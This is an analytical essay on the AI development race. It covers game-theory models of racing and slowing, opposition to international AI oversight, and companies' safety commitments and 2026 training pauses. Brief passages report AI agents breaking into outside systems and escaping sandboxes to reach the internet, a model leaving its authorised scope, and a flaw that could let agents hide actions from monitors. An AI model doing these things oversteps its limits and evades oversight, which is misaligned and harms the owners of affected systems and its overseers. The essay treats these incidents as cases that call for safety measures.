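Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, prestige and safety. A's number comes first.

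| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Promises to slow don't help, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

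Because racing is always better by exactly 1, an expected penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice whatever the other developer does. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. A penalty below 1 fails even if inspectors catch every violation. A penalty of 2 works only if they catch more than half, and a penalty of 10 works if they catch more than a tenth.

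Now suppose the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because it would rush and might lose control of its own system, while the other payoffs stay the same. If B slows, A should slow too, because it gets 3 by slowing and only 2.5 by racing. If B races, A should still race, because 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The outcome is stable if both slow or both race, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

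Here, the developers can slow down without the threat of punishment if each is confident enough that the other will too. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from slowing and 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing is better when *q* is above two-thirds. An expected penalty of just 0.25 for racing would lower that threshold to one-half.

The chance of disaster could determine which game the developers are in. Suppose a lone racer gets the 4 if all goes well and 0 if there is a disaster. Any chance of disaster above 25% then brings its expected payoff below 3, the payoff when both developers slow, and creates an assurance game. At 37.5%, for example, the expected payoff is 2.5. At 10%, it is still 3.6, so racing remains tempting. Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. A developer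 that believed this would score a catastrophe far below 0. At a 10% risk, any score below −6 would make it prefer slowing when its rival slows.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a more detailed version of the race. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Teams differ in how much they mind losing, which is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

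A leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, because the rival could win by taking even fewer. In a model of two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5.

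In the model, teams also tend to take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. An oversight system that told every developer how far ahead its rivals were could therefore speed up the race. But the model has no inspectors, agreements or penalties, so it doesn't show what happens when developers learn that their rivals have slowed down, which is the information they need in the assurance game. An oversight body could try to collect information about both capabilities and compliance, but share only whether each developer was keeping the agreement.

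### Which game are the developers playing?

Bengio told the Security Council that the AI race is the product of the companies' own choices and "not a law of nature." He also said the companies are able to slow down, which they had said they would do if they could.

This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't show which game the companies are in. Players in a prisoner's dilemma are also free to slow down, and they race because each does better by racing. If Bengio means companies would slow down once they trusted one another, credible assurance would be enough. Governments would need penalties or the power to refuse permission if he means companies could slow down but prefer the profits of racing. His call for licensing suggests he doesn't want to rely on the companies to make the right choice.

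Altman also denied that OpenAI was locked in a race. He said the company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His claim doesn't show that other companies would do the same.

Neither version of the game predicts unilateral slowing, because a developer that slows while its rival races gets 0 in both. If OpenAI can slow alone for as long as safety requires without serious harm to itself, the game's payoffs don't describe its situation, and it needs little outside pressure. A more modest explanation is that a short pause harms a developer much less than falling a generation behind. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but it had just had a serious accident and needed to fix the cause. ABC News notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the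 week after their chief executives called for pacing the frontier. A company can slow its research and still sell what it has finished, so the releases don't prove bad faith, but they do suggest that neither company was making a large commercial sacrifice.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but he added that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Even if Anthropic kept its promise, that would not restrain a less careful rival, which could still cause a disaster.

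The most useful evidence would be how a developer acted when it knew its rivals had slowed down. If it kept racing, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If it slowed down too, it would be in an assurance game. Nobody has been able to run this test because the leading developers have never all slowed down together in a way each could check.

Companies' promises to slow down give their rivals little assurance. In both games, a developer does better if its rival slows, even when it plans to race itself. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to slow down, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out about games of this kind in 1990. Assurance would have to come from something harder to fake, such as inspections.

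Developers also face this choice repeatedly, which affects whether slowing is worthwhile. Suppose A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma, but each slows only until the other races, then races forever. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 in every later round. Slowing is then worthwhile if the developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Leading models change every few weeks, so this kind of cooperation seems possible as long as rivals can detect cheating.

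Automated AI research could make mutual restraint much harder to sustain. If one developer's AI improved the next model quickly enough, a secret head start might become permanent, and the others would have no later chance to retaliate. *Pacing the Frontier* expresses concern about this kind of acceleration. Such acceleration would also let a developer gain more by racing ahead alone, at least if it expected to keep control of its AI.

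The assurance game probably fits short pauses after a frightening incident, when the danger is obvious and companies would lose little by stopping. A trusted way to confirm that rivals have paused might be enough to sustain them. A slowdown of a year or more looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that cheated could gain a great deal. A long agreement should therefore include penalties from the start, because they would be hard to add once someone had an advantage to protect.

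### What changes when a third developer stays outside

So far, the game doesn't require a treaty. If A and B are OpenAI and Anthropic, a US law could impose the penalty on both, and neither would have to trust the other. The case for a treaty depends on there being a developer that the law doesn't cover, such as DeepSeek.

Suppose a third developer, C, races whatever the others do. Any developer that slows while another races gets 0, and if more than one races, each racer gets 1. A and B can no longer reach the outcome in which each gets 3. If both slow, each gets 0, but A can get 1 by breaking the agreement and racing.

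This removes the advantage of the assurance game. Even if A is sure that B will slow, it should still race, because C will race. An expected penalty above 1 would keep A and B slow, but each would then get 0, instead of the 1 they would get if all raced without an agreement. A and B would have good reason to lobby against such a law, and a government that wanted its own companies to win would have good reason not to pass it. According to Axios, US companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China.

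The three-player version is too pessimistic if C is well behind. If C trails by the four months that Epoch AI estimates for the best open-weight models, A and B could slow somewhat and stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. C may also depend on the leaders' progress. If it trains its model on the outputs of theirs, a method called distillation, it will have less to copy when they slow down.

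A lead of a few months could allow time for extra testing or better security, but not for a pause of several years. C would have every reason to use such a pause to catch up. For a long slowdown, the members would have to bring C into the agreement or deny it the means to race. Krueger favours restricting the means, and sees computer chips as a key place to intervene. He told the Canadian committee that if nobody anywhere could obtain huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, the race would not continue at close to its current pace.

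## Why do opponents reject international oversight?

The US government is the most important opponent because it has authority over most of the leading developers. It objects to giving any international body control over AI, though not to discussing AI with other governments. Technology executives and free-market researchers share several of its arguments. Some developing countries worry instead that others will write the rules and decide who gets the technology.

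### What the US government objects to

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). But an Associated Press report in The Journal quotes him as wanting "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules as such.

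The administration has since hardened its position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI, Axios (2025) reported. In New Delhi five months later, he offered "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), this means owning and using the best technology to benefit one's own people. The offer was partly a sales pitch, since he invited other countries to build with American components. A government that accepts will have more reason to care how American companies test their models.

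President Trump went further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI and saying the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Arab News. He has also dismissed the risks as a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. The day after his speech, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. That incident casts doubt on the view that companies have their systems under control, though it doesn't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe.

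Kratsios made a more careful case to the Security Council on 23 September. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, and that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf while other countries did the same for their own people. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so the Council should help countries share best practices and build expertise at home.

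He is right that a ministry without engineers can do little with a test result, but expertise alone would not give Kenya's regulator the right to examine a model in California. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already answered the complaint about sovereignty in 2025. He said that regulation would stay in sovereign jurisdictions and the UN would provide platforms for cooperation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

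In November 2026, Trump told a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. But he opposed any globalist regulation and said he would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

Russia takes a similar view. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be among governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A consensus rule would let a single government block any decision.

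### China's position

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said in 2025 that China supports a central role for the UN in governing AI. A year later, its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that tech giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to preserve their technological edge, and called for more open-source development, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

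Fu asked the world to give development and security equal weight, and neither Xinhua nor dpa-AFX reports him asking anyone to slow down. Giving them equal weight is compatible with safety tests and perhaps licences, but it is hard to reconcile with a long pause. Beijing would also have a practical reason to refuse a pause, since a freeze at today's capabilities would preserve the American lead.

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions, which is true of the UN's role but less true of the pace of AI development. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Fu did not propose a pause either. China's enthusiasm for the UN therefore doesn't show that it supports a slowdown.

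### Would rules cost the United States its lead?

Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If AI is such a race, a country that slows down could give its rival a military and economic advantage that no later treaty could reverse. Democracies may also keep their promises more reliably than autocracies, because courts, journalists and whistleblowers expose cheating.

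Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a related argument about domestic rules in November 2025. He told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and criticised Western cynicism and the prospect of separate regulations in 50 US states. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" the US. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells AI chips and has wanted to sell more of them in China.

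Ohemeng-Boamah replies in the Mail & Guardian that mistrust between Washington and Beijing strengthens the case for standards that both can verify. Such standards help only if verification works. A more immediate reply is that some rules delay the leader much less than others.

Suppose American companies lead by 17 weeks, and a new law requires a six-week test before each release. A company can train its next model while testers examine the last one, so its lead in released models falls once, to 11 weeks, and stays there. If the law instead stops training for six weeks every year and the rival never stops, the lead disappears in less than three years. Concern about losing the lead is therefore a strong argument against a one-sided halt but a fairly weak one against testing, unless the tests keep finding problems that take months to fix. Trump's own estimate of the lead also supports testing,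 because a country that is far ahead can most easily accept a six-week delay.

### What would delay cost?

Vance put AI on a par with the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, 2025). If he is right, delaying AI could cause large losses, and in medicine people would die. Regulators tend to undercount these deaths because nobody can name the patients whom an unapproved treatment would have saved.

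Drug regulation shows that oversight can both reduce innovation and prevent harm. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, and judged that the law had harmed patients more than it helped them. But Congress passed it after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Few of them were born in the United States, because a government reviewer there had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

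Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the next generation of models would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a disaster would kill 100 million people. A three-month delay would mean 250,000 more deaths, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. A five-year halt would mean five million more deaths, so it must cut the chance by more than five percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should reject the halt but could still accept the three-month delay.

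Those sums probably overstate the cost of delay, because doctors and scientists can still use existing models while the next one is on hold. Waiting three months for a model would also matter little to a clinic without reliable electricity. The Straits Times reports that the World Bank thinks AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade, but only if they act quickly on power, connectivity and skills.

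Amodei, who wants more oversight, also stresses AI's benefits. He told the Security Council about a molecular machine that might become a new way to edit genes, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic had announced the discovery that day, although a Copenhagen group told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Anthropic's model.

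Free-market critics favour what they call permissionless innovation, which lets companies try new things by default and punishes any harm afterwards. In *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that Europe's more cautious model has hindered AI growth and investment. He may be right about European regulation in general. But he was writing in February 2025, six months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so those duties can explain little of the shortfall he saw.

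Punishing companies after the harm is done also works badly for the largest harms. As the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984, the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. No AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that "this is not a choice between progress and safety" (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He is right about a quick test that prevents an accident, but not about a halt of several years, and supporters of such a halt should admit that it would give up real benefits.

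### Would a standard soon be wrong?

The pacing problem affects diplomats as well as legislators. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. A treaty could lock in a rule just as it became obsolete, and governments might then rely on it while the danger shifted to something the rule didn't cover.

The EU's compute threshold shows how this could happen. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Epoch AI's rough estimates put DeepSeek-V4-Pro just under that threshold, at about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although it performs nearly as well as GPT-5. The estimates are too uncertain to establish which side of the threshold the model falls on, but a threshold that lawmakers negotiated in 2023 clearly fits the models of 2026 less well.

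The Act allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold and change the threshold without new legislation. A treaty could similarly let a technical committee set its thresholds. However, that would strengthen Kratsios's objection, because officials abroad could then change an American company's duties without a vote in Congress. States have to give up either some speed in updating the rules or some democratic control over them.

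Some rules need less updating. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is defined by a purpose rather than a numerical threshold, so it would make as much sense in ten years as it does now. A shared format for incident reports should also stay useful longer than a list of dangerous test scores.

### Would the big companies write the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Vance applied the idea to AI in Paris. When a large incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, he also complained that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, made it too hard for small companies to sell in Europe.

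Some evidence supports his complaint. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, which benefited Google and Facebook. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

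A safety audit could have the same effect because it costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Regulators can fix this by exempting developers that spend little on training.

Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would exclude every open one, whatever its developer's size. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models stop a few companies from accumulating too much power. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, so even he accepts that some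 models may be too dangerous to release openly.

Huang has voiced the same suspicion about Amodei. In June 2025 he accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang also said that safe development should happen in the open. Neither Huang nor Zuckerberg was discussing an international body, but both arguments would apply to a body that licensed developers.

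Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, argued to the Security Council that open models should remain available. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He considers unequal access to AI a bigger danger than powerful AI, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. But he also asked for more transparency across the industry, so a company can favour open models and still support outside scrutiny.

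There is a serious risk that companies will capture any regulator that needs their help to understand their products. But an international body may not be easier to capture than a national one. For example, Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so Beijing would probably resist an international rule that shut them out in favour of OpenAI. If a US regulator proposed the same rule, no opponent would have comparable power.

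### Would a body that could halt AI be too powerful?

Kratsios objects to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, made the argument in more detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably fail and would concentrate power among those allowed to continue.

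A worldwide halt would require an authority that knew about every large data centre, including secret ones, and could enter or disable them. It would have to overcome governments that resisted, for as long as suitable chips existed. Someone would also have to decide who could continue using advanced AI for defence or research, and those users might become more powerful than everyone else. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would make tyranny more durable, because no freer country would be left to provide a refuge or an example. A global authority over AI would be much narrower than a world government, but if AI becomes as important as Trump expects, controlling it would be a large part of what governments do.

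Supporters reply that power is already becoming concentrated. Bengio named concentration of power as one of the three main threats from AI, alongside misuse and loss of control. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Rejecting an international authority would leave those decisions with a few companies and the one or two governments that can regulate them.

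States could also divide the powers. International inspectors might report violations, but only national governments could halt work, each on its own territory. An emergency halt might expire after 60 days unless members voted to renew it. These limits would make abuse harder, but they would also weaken the system, since the US government could refuse to act against an American company.

If the Security Council were responsible for enforcement, each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto any action against its own companies. The Council could order a halt in Brazil or India but not in the two countries where developers build most frontier models.

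### Who would get access?

At the September meeting, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries must not merely receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that poorly governed AI could leave such countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. Neither opposed safety rules, and The Straits Times reports that leaders from the Global South urged coordinated action.

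The fear that safety rules could restrict access is still reasonable. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a chip export rule that would have capped, on security grounds, how much advanced computing power most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. Companies can also decide that complying with a market's rules is not worth the effort. In 2024, Meta withheld a model from the EU, a market of 450 million people, because it found the regulation there too unpredictable. A company would give up much less by skipping a small country such as Belize.

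The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right circumstances.

Kratsios encourages country-by-country regulation, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). That could make access worse. If 100 countries each required their own test, a developer might complete only the richest countries' tests. If they all accepted one test, a small country could benefit from it at almost no extra cost to the developer. Ohemeng-Boamah asks for something similar, along with money for regulators and a formal voice for countries without frontier developers. Those countries could then insist that the common test cover their languages.

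### What opponents already accept

The US government supports some international AI standards, but only if they are American. One official told a conference that the administration would use diplomacy to promote American AI cybersecurity standards abroad (Starks, *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards*, 2026). The government has also agreed to a channel with China for warnings about AI incidents. In 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance.

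Free-market critics do not reject every safeguard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called a voluntary framework from the White House and leading companies "in many ways a positive step".

The arguments about lost benefits and concentrated power are much stronger against a body that can refuse permission or order a halt than against one that collects incident reports. The worry about sovereignty applies to any binding duty, however small, but not to a voluntary exchange of information. Even shared testing methods could suffer from poor standards or capture, since a committee might choose a bad test or one that suits its members' companies. Sharing information could also shorten a country's lead if it revealed how a model works.

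The hardest case is requiring developers to let foreign evaluators test a model before release. The evaluators could not block the release, so the strongest objections do not apply. But the requirement would be binding, it could expose trade secrets, and a bad result would put pressure on the developer to delay the release. American officials who willingly exchange testing methods with other countries could still reasonably refuse it.

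## Do companies' own promises and pauses hold under competition?

Where governments impose no binding duties, oversight depends on whether companies restrain themselves. Companies have been promising to do so since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training. Companies have kept their promises to test models and publish information reasonably well, but their promises to stop have proved much weaker.

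### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft, but none of the eight was a promise to slow down.

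At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit nine months later and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no one had the job of checking them.

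Some companies were soon late with their safety documents. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025, promised an updated version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

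In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight earlier commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

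The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies published, which can differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 companies made no models that produce either. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have taken the same steps without them. Wang and colleagues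 recommend more precise promises, with a public progress report after, for example, six months.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a broader set of safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest of the eight companies, with a C+ each. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

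### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company had to strengthen its safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities, and to pause training if the safeguards fell behind, until they caught up. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model in May 2025, but it is not publicly known to have paused training under the policy. In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "so far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well."

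Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In exchange, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

The change makes sense in the race game, where a developer that slows down alone gets the worst result. But it removes the promise when a rival is close behind, which is when the public would need it most. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competition. Anthropic could presumably still comply by raising its own threshold for intolerable risk.

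Even the older promise was conditional, because the 2024 version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without them. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in 2025. With such exceptions, one less careful competitor can release a company from its promise.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main cases of restraint in the second half of 2026. In every case, the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume, if it did. Several cases involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage comes after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

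| Date | What the company did | What preceded it | Length | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy | The Hugging Face break-in in July | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | None published for the pause, though METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Claude models had entered outside systems during evaluations | Several weeks | None published |
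| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and their evaluation and use with tools | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | None published |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | A later version, Astra 6.2, was out by late November | Outsiders could see that no release came, but could not check the test results |
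| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January | Indirect: Anthropic also told investors about a delay |

OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, when reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had sent teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and the agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet. The company then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions, so it used the pause to improve safety.

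However, OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A government relying on the company's announcements could have thought the pause was in force for three weeks after it ended. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

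OpenAI continued the Astra line after shelving GPT-6.1. *AI #196*, a late-November update by the blogger thezvi, mentions the release of Astra 6.2. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, so the release doesn't show that the company ignored its own tests. Either way, the public effect was a gap of weeks between models.

Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company needed time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Newly trained models that advance the frontier must now wait 14 days before Anthropic uses them to develop future models, although safety work is exempt.

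*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original start date, and the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as other research. But the newsletter also gives a reason to believe the claim. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits, which gave investors some protection that the rest of the public lacked.

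### Amodei's plan and the embedded evaluators

Amodei published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have, rather than a halt. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

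The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same, while Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

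Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own rules while it trains a model, and they would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An ordinary safety test examines a finished model at one point in time, but an evaluator inside the company could also learn that engineers had skipped a security check, or that a training run had restarted three weeks before the announcement.

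Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review support part of this complaint.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine, because a firm that depends on a client's money has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

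An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce this problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For one group of factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund and let someone else choose the evaluators.

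The idea that outsiders could trigger a pause predates Amodei's plan. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer stop certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause related work, and each would resume only once it met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models. This addresses a weakness of the 2026 pauses, under which a rival could keep working on the same dangerous capability.

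Developers would also need a way to measure progress. According to thezvi, OpenAI published data in November on how its pretraining had improved, measured by perplexity, and proposed using the same measure for pacing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower number means better predictions. But perplexity in pretraining wouldn't measure gains from the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which is the kind of training OpenAI paused in August.

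Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In 2025 Hassabis had already suggested an international centre for joint AI research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a separate body to monitor unsafe projects. Google has nevertheless kept releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, just as Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

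### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety on 29 September. Its full title, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the same document under the second half of that title.

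Under the accord, each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

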